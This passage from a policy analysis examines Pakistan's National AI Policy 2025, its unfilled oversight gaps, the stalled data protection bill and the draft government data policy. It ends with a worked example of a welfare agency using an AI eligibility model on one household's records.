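Khawaja has called the policy a commitment to "responsible innovation" and summed up the state's role as "private sector-led and government-enabled". The policy's numerical targets mostly concern innovation. The annual targets are 200,000 people trained in AI, 20,000 paid internships, 3,000 postgraduate scholarships and at least 400 funded projects. At least 30 per cent of the research fund run by Ignite, the government's technology fund, would go to AI. Local companies would receive subsidies and tax exemptions for adopting AI.

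The table of actions at the end of the policy has 26 entries. One creates the AI Directorate and two concern sandboxes. None covers the public register, impact assessments or audits, so the table lists no lead agency or deadline for those safeguards.

Some of the adoption targets are also inconsistent, which makes it harder to tell whether the ministry has met them. The table sets a target of one million people trained by 2027, but a programme training 200,000 a year would need five years to reach it. The policy also promises computing access for at least 100 academic institutions in one place and for 150 in another.

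Planned funding has since grown. On 27 October 2026 Tariq Fazal Chaudhry, the parliamentary affairs minister, told the Senate that the government had announced a one-billion-dollar investment in AI by 2030, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026). He included "responsible AI governance" in the national effort, along with infrastructure, skills, research, startups and financing. The report gives no breakdown, so the share for testing and oversight is unknown. Khawaja cited the same commitment at the Margalla Dialogue two weeks after Chaudhry's statement, The Express Tribune reported.

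Khawaja believes that AI changes jobs more than it ends them. The training programmes follow from that view, since workers whose tasks change need new skills. However, her ministry will struggle to find out whether she is right, because the policy's indicators measure growth in AI-based jobs and job postings but not jobs lost. Under these indicators, a call centre that hired five AI specialists and dismissed fifty agents would count as progress.

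### The Digital Rights Foundation's objections

In August 2025 the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, published a clause-by-clause analysis of the policy, also titled *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025*. The foundation praised the policy's ambition and its provisions on audits and disclosure, but complained that MoITT had excluded civil society from the core consultation and had not disclosed whom it consulted or how it used their comments.

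Khawaja said on 23 July, before the analysis appeared, that the policy followed consultations, but ARY News did not report a list of participants. The policy names the committee that worked on it, whose members came mainly from ministries, universities, research bodies and the technology industry. One member has no stated affiliation, and none is listed with a digital rights group. The complaint therefore looks fair as far as the committee is concerned, though MoITT may have heard from such groups in other ways.

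The Digital Rights Foundation also found no legal basis for the AI Council, no procedure for appointing its members and no quorum or voting rule. The Council cannot force anyone to comply or penalise those who do not. The Foundation wants it to be independent of the state and able to assess how government actions affect human rights. The policy reserves seats for outside experts, but this is a weak answer while the minister chairs the Council and it is unclear who would choose the experts.

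The policy aims to preserve Pakistan's "cultural identity" and promote "local narratives", and the Foundation also fears that officials could use these vague phrases to justify censorship. It has a similar concern about the terms "disinformation" and "fake news". Khawaja's own warning about foreign models and Pakistani culture gives the phrases about culture a more benign meaning, such as building models that know local languages. But the policy does not limit them to that meaning, and the government had already widened criminal liability for false information in 2025.

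The Foundation's analysis overstates its case in places. The Foundation faults the policy for lacking an explicit commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but the policy's objectives name that document, as the Foundation acknowledges a few pages later. It also finds no explicit requirement to prevent bias, although a clause on training for women aims to stop developers from building gender bias into AI systems. That clause is narrow and has no enforcement mechanism, so the broader criticism still holds.

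Its main remedy is a national AI law modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses and places heavier duties on high-risk systems. Sorting by risk would supply the definitions that the policy lacks. Copying the Act in full would also require assessors and inspectors, whom Pakistan would have to train, so MoITT's argument about capacity has some force. Parliament could start with a short list of banned uses and a duty to register government systems, neither of which requires a large inspectorate.

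### One ministry as promoter and check

In December 2026 the federal government widened MoITT's role by adding clause 14-B to the Rules of Business of 1973, according to Malik (2026) in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI*. Federal bodies, even those whose main work lies outside technology, must now consult MoITT when they make decisions about using AI, develop digital policies, or decide how to secure their systems and protect the data they hold. A search did not find the official notification, so the clause's exact wording is uncertain.

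One practical argument for the rule is that other institutions had begun writing their own AI rules. In October the Election Commission proposed 12 amendments covering AI use by parties, the media and election observers, including a ban on deceptive deepfakes (The Express Tribune, *ECP proposes 12 amendments to regulate AI, curb misuse in elections*, 2026). Days later the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, proposed compulsory labels on AI content (Ahmed, *Attaullah Tarar Proposes National Cybersecurity Council, Mandatory AI Content Labelling*, 2026). A ministry with technical staff could spot conflicting definitions before they reached the public and warn a welfare agency against buying a poor product.

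Malik does not report that MoITT, once consulted, can block a decision, or that an agency must publish the advice it receives. The rule as he describes it covers federal bodies, but not private companies or the provincial governments that run most police forces, schools and hospitals.

The greater difficulty is that Khawaja is responsible for the growth of the IT industry and is also to chair the council that reviews AI policy, while her ministry now advises other departments on whether and how to use AI. Suppose MoITT encouraged a department to adopt a ranking system that later proved unfair to Balochi speakers. An honest review would have to examine MoITT's own advice, and the minister who promoted adoption would preside over that review. Many governments have one ministry write both industrial policy and technical rules, which can work if a separate body investigates complaints and punishes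 breaches. Pakistan has not yet created such a body for AI.

The Pakistan Digital Authority is the most plausible existing body to oversee AI, provided the National Digital Commission assigns it that role. But Khawaja convenes the Authority's Oversight Committee, and she would chair the AI Council, on which the Authority's head would sit. The prime minister could weaken her ties to the Authority without a new AI law, by giving the Council an outside chair and having the Commission assign AI oversight to the Authority.

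## The data protection bill and the rules for government data

The AI Directorate is waiting for a data protection commission, which depends on the Personal Data Protection Bill. In 2024 Khawaja promised to bring the bill to parliament that August, but Pakistan still has no such law. Her ministry has meanwhile drafted a policy for data held by federal bodies. It offers citizens several of the same rights as the bill, but no independent regulator to enforce them.

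### The 2023 draft

The published text of the bill dates from 2023 and largely mirrors the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). A hospital or bank would have to specify a purpose before it collected personal data, collect only what that purpose required, and not later use the data in a way that conflicted with it. If it relied on a person's consent, the person could withdraw that consent by written notice.

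The draft has stricter rules for "sensitive" and "critical" personal data. It generally requires explicit consent for both, and it lists conditions that can justify using them, such as medical care, employment duties, legal proceedings and functions conferred by law. The last condition is broad enough for a tax office to rely on it for much of its ordinary work.

People could ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it, erase it or hand over a copy. They could also object to processing likely to cause them damage or distress. Organisations would have to register with the commission or notify it, and those the commission classed as "significant" would have to appoint a data protection officer. After a breach that put people's rights at risk, the organisation would have to tell the commission and the people affected, within 72 hours where feasible.

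Critical data could not leave Pakistan, and the commission would decide which parts of sensitive data had to stay. Other personal data could go to a country with adequate legal protection. It could go elsewhere under safeguards such as a binding contract, or with the person's explicit consent if that did not conflict with Pakistan's public interest or national security.

The proposed National Commission for Personal Data Protection would hear complaints, investigate breaches and impose fines, including up to two million US dollars for unlawful processing. People would have to complain to the organisation concerned before going to the commission. As well as protecting people from misuse of their data, the commission would devise a mechanism for sharing sensitive data with the government on grounds of public order or national security.

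### How the bill would reach AI

The draft includes a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Chambers also describes the protection more narrowly, as covering automated decisions and profiling that cause significant harm. If a company's software rejected a job applicant without human involvement, she could object to the method itself under the broad reading, but under the narrow one she would also have to show that the rejection did her significant harm. The company could also avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every rejection, because the decision would then not be based "solely" on automated processing.

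The general rules would probably affect AI companies more often. A hospital that collected scans to treat patients could not freely reuse them to train a diagnostic model. A bank that pasted customers' complaints into a chatbot on a foreign server would be sending personal data abroad, so the transfer rules would apply. A company whose app processed children's data would need to verify their ages and obtain a guardian's consent, and could not track them or target them with advertisements. Developers who gather posts from social media might be helped by a condition covering sensitive data that a person has deliberately made public.

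None of these provisions requires anyone to test a model for accuracy or bias. MoITT has argued that data rules should come before an AI law. The bill would provide a basis for an AI law but could not replace one.

A later draft may exist. A ministry representative told a policy meeting that MoITT had finalised a data protection law that was ready to enter the legislative process, according to The News' *Pakistan’s digital future hinges on data governance reforms*. The report is undated, but its references to the Digital Nation Pakistan Act suggest 2025 or later. Outside lawyers and commentators do not seem to have seen any revised text, because Chambers in March 2026 and Saifullah Khan in August were still discussing the 2023 version.

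### Missed deadlines

Khawaja told Samaa TV in an interview that the bill would go to parliament in August "in whatever form", and the ministry was due to finish the draft by the end of July. The report is undated, but her title is given as minister of state, a rank she held from March 2024 to February 2025, so the month must be August 2024. No law resulted from that target or from a 14-day extension given to the ministry in March 2025, and in November 2026 she described the law as still in development.

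Samaa TV attributes the lack of progress since 2018 to disagreements among stakeholders. International platforms, including Facebook, had reservations about some provisions, and Khawaja had held two meetings with international stakeholders. The main dispute was about sending data abroad. Pakistan's security agencies, by contrast, wanted the bill passed because the country had no protection for data that crossed its borders.

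Khawaja told the channel, "We have said that sensitive data cannot be allowed to cross borders." Her position was stricter than the 2023 draft, which bars only critical data outright and lets the commission decide how to treat sensitive data. She may have been using "sensitive" loosely, but a foreign company deciding where to store its data would need to know whether she meant sensitive or critical data.

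She also told companies that parliament could amend the bill after passing it. That is a sensible way to end a long negotiation, but companies could not count on a quick amendment when the first version had already taken six years, and later changes might weaken citizens' rights.

Meanwhile, the leaks continued. Khan cites a government inquiry that reportedly found that the personal details of 2.7 million citizens in NADRA's records had been compromised between 2019 and 2023. In May 2025 the national cyber emergency team warned about an unencrypted database that held login details for over 180 million internet users. A data protection law would have given victims a regulator to complain to, even if it could not have prevented every theft. But the 2023 draft has no procedure for collective claims, so the 2.7 million people would have had to complain individually.

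Khawaja's export target is another reason to pass the law. Khan puts Pakistan's IT exports at about 4.5 billion dollars, less than a fifth of that target. Foreign banks and hospitals often have to keep personal data in places with adequate legal protection, and he argues that Pakistani software firms may face extra contract terms or lose such work. He concedes that a statute alone would not be enough for Pakistan to be recognised as having adequate protection. Still, his argument weakens the idea that regulation and growth conflict, at least for firms that sell data services abroad.

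### The bill that went first

The government was in much more of a hurry with the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill. Hussain reports in *Pakistani lawmakers push back on govt's haste over 'Digital Nation' bill* that Khawaja presented it to the National Assembly on a Monday in late 2024, and the government sought the IT committee's approval the next day. Officials warned that delay could jeopardize $78 million from the World Bank for the Digital Economy Enhancement Project.

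Committee members wanted wider consultation, particularly with the provinces, and several worried about misuse of data. Ahmed Atiq Anwar called it dangerous to centralise data under one ministry and asked what would happen if someone pressured officials to misuse or leak it. The chairman, Syed Aminul Haque, put off the decision until the following day.

Khawaja answered that the project cost money every day and would be delayed by months if the bill was not approved at once. She wanted the infrastructure for a national digital system ready by 14 August 2025. The president signed the act in January 2025, but in October 2026 she was still saying that Pakistan was building the data exchange central to that system. The World Bank's money may have been at risk, but a few more weeks spent on safeguards would have added little to a delay of more than a year.

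Her position on centralisation is less clear. Hussain paraphrases her as saying that a single system would integrate all national databases and centralise data management, yet she has also said that the government would not centralise the data. Both statements can be true if each institution keeps its own records and a central exchange carries requests between them. A breach at one ministry would then not expose everyone's records. Anwar's worry would remain, because an official allowed to query several institutions could still build a detailed profile of one person.

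### The draft policy for government data

MoITT published the draft National Data Governance Policy in June 2026 and took comments until 10 July, as Profit's *Govt seeks feedback on draft Data Governance Policy 2026* (2026) reported. Khawaja said that rapid digitisation had made such rules necessary and that the ministry would officially issue the policy after incorporating feedback. In November she said this would take a couple of weeks. In early December the policy's adoption was still unconfirmed.

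Under the draft, public bodies hold data in trust for citizens and do not own it. People could find out who in the government had accessed their personal data, when and why. A public body could restrict this right only on legal grounds, and would have to record its reasons. If a clerk looked up a neighbour's tax record out of curiosity, the neighbour could discover it. However, this depends on accurate logs, and if the clerk used a colleague's password, the log would show the colleague's name.

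After a breach, a public body would have to notify the Pakistan Digital Authority "without undue delay" and warn citizens if the risk to them was high. The 2023 bill set a limit of 72 hours, which makes compliance easier to check.

The policy would cover federal ministries, regulators and state companies, along with contractors that process data for them. The contractors' duties directly affect the software industry, whose association, P@SHA, circulated a briefing for members, *Deconstructing Pakistan's Data Governance Draft Policy* (Leeza and Iqbal, 2026). The draft does not cover personal data outside the public sector, such as data held by a private hospital or a shopping app. It also exempts judicial proceedings and certain national security, defence and parliamentary matters, and only encourages the provinces to adopt it or write their own policies.

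### Rights without a regulator

Critics of the draft mostly like its principles. The Digital Rights Foundation (2026) praised its public registry of automated decision systems and its right to "meaningful human review" of automated decisions. That right is stronger in one respect than the 2023 bill's protection against solely automated decisions, since a clerk approving a decision without reading it would hardly count as meaningful review.

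The draft would be difficult to enforce. It lists no fines, and it gives effect to people's rights "as provided by applicable personal data protection law", but Pakistan has no such law. Saleem Ullah (2026) points out in *A data policy without a spine* that the draft states this. Ullah, a practising lawyer, objects that the Pakistan Digital Authority, barely a year old, would write the rules, enforce compliance and settle disputes between ministries, with no separate law or court to back it. The Digital Rights Foundation adds that the Authority would also grant approvals and receive breach notices, with no independent appeal against its decisions.

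The Authority can refer a ministry that disobeys it to the prime minister's commission, but a citizen whose data the ministry mishandled would have no control over whether the Authority does so.

The Foundation also considers the national security exemption too broad and vague, and fears that officials could use it against journalists, lawyers and minorities. There is some reason for concern about insiders, too. In early 2026 a committee discussed public employees stealing and selling citizens' data, and a few months later there was a breach at the Capital Development Authority.

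Its main demand is that the government should not put WASL, the national data exchange, into operation until parliament has passed the bill and an independent regulator is working. It cites Kenyan courts that halted digital identity schemes because the government had not assessed their effect on data protection, and a Jamaican court that struck down an identity law in 2019. These cases are a weaker guide to Pakistan because Article 14 is worded narrowly. Saleem Ullah, by contrast, does not want to shelve the policy.

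A complete halt would leave ministries sharing data as they do now, possibly without a reliable log. It would be more practical to open WASL first to requests that reveal little, and hold back health records, fingerprints and large-scale profiling until the law exists.

Khawaja came closest to replying when she promised to incorporate feedback. The ministry has not yet published the final text, which will show whether it did so.

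### AI as the final layer

Khawaja spoke on a World Bank panel about digital government in Seoul in October 2026. Dunya News' *Pakistan building digital infrastructure to support inclusive, trusted AI services* (2026) paraphrases her as saying that AI was the final layer of public services, not the first. She warned that governments that skip the foundations get "pilots that never scale and systems that citizens do not trust".

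Dunya News mentions four foundations but describes only three:

- **Identity:** NADRA provides verified identities to more than 100 million Pakistanis and is extending the system so that people can prove who they are online and give consent there.
- **Payments:** Raast, the central bank's instant payment system, delivers the money.
- **Data exchange:** WASL will let institutions share records, with every transaction authenticated, encrypted and logged.

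The fourth is safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026), which is based on a ministry statement. Khawaja was referring to the National Data Governance Policy, then still a draft, which was described as a single rulebook for classifying, sharing, protecting and publishing public data. By her own reasoning, large-scale AI services should wait at least until the ministry has issued the policy. Her critics would say they should also wait until the data protection bill becomes law.

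Pakistan is also building Buraq, a language model trained on Urdu and regional languages, and buying computing capacity so that Pakistani data stays in the country. The draft policy also requires the most sensitive government data to be hosted domestically. The Digital Rights Foundation doubts that Pakistan has enough data centres or reliable electricity, and would allow trusted foreign servers in the meantime if the data were encrypted and Pakistan held the keys. That seems reasonable for storage, since a badly run local server can be less safe than a well-run foreign one. Applying it to AI is harder, because a model normally has to work on decrypted data.

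### One household's data

Khawaja's example in Seoul was an AI model that identifies a household eligible for assistance, after which the payment system delivers the money. The reports do not list the records such a model would use. Suppose a mother in rural Balochistan applies for support, and the welfare agency's model considers her family's size, income and land:

1. NADRA confirms her identity and supplies her family details. Its digital identity system records her consent.
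2. The agency requests her income from the tax board and her land records from the province through WASL, which checks her consent and logs each request.
3. The model estimates whether the household qualifies.
4. If it does, Raast sends the money.

The draft policy provides two ways to avoid sending full records through WASL. Selective disclosure reveals only the necessary part of a record, and zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The tax board could confirm that her income was below the threshold without telling the agency what she earned.

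Consent may protect her less than the Seoul speech suggests. The draft also allows personal data to be used to perform public functions, and paying welfare is one, so the agency might not need her consent. If it did ask, a mother who needed the money for food could hardly refuse.

If the model rejected her because the land register wrongly listed her late father's farm as hers, the draft policy would let her find out which officials had accessed her data, obtain a copy, ask for a correction and request human review. The registry should show that the agency used an automated system. The WASL log would show that the agency had requested her land record, but not how much weight the model gave it.

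The land register belongs to the province, which the policy does not bind. The Digital Rights Foundation notes that the draft does not settle who is responsible when a provincial error passes through WASL and harms someone who relies on a federal service. A federal reviewer might approve her payment this time, but the same error could stop the next one.

A family that never applied would be worse off. If the agency ran the model over existing records to find eligible households and missed that family, it would receive no refusal to contest. Only a check of the people the model left out would reveal the mistake.

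The access log could endanger her. The Foundation says relatives can already obtain a family member's information at NADRA centres without that person's consent, and warns that central registers and access logs put women in abusive homes at particular risk. If she had fled a violent husband, a log showing which district office had opened her file might help him find her. The agency would have to show her the log while keeping it from her family.

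The draft policy could give her most of the information she needed, but only a statute could create a commission outside the welfare agency with legal power to investigate her complaint and fine the agency. A statute could also cover private firms that the policy does not, such as a lender that bought her details to offer her loans. And because laws that protect data rights override the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, parliament could give her a right of appeal to the courts, which the act now denies her.

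But a fine would not replace the payments she had missed. The Digital Rights Foundation wants victims of breaches and unlawful disclosure to be compensated, and points to Kenya, whose data regulator had issued 184 compensation orders by January 2026. To help this mother, parliament would have to extend compensation to losses from inaccurate records.
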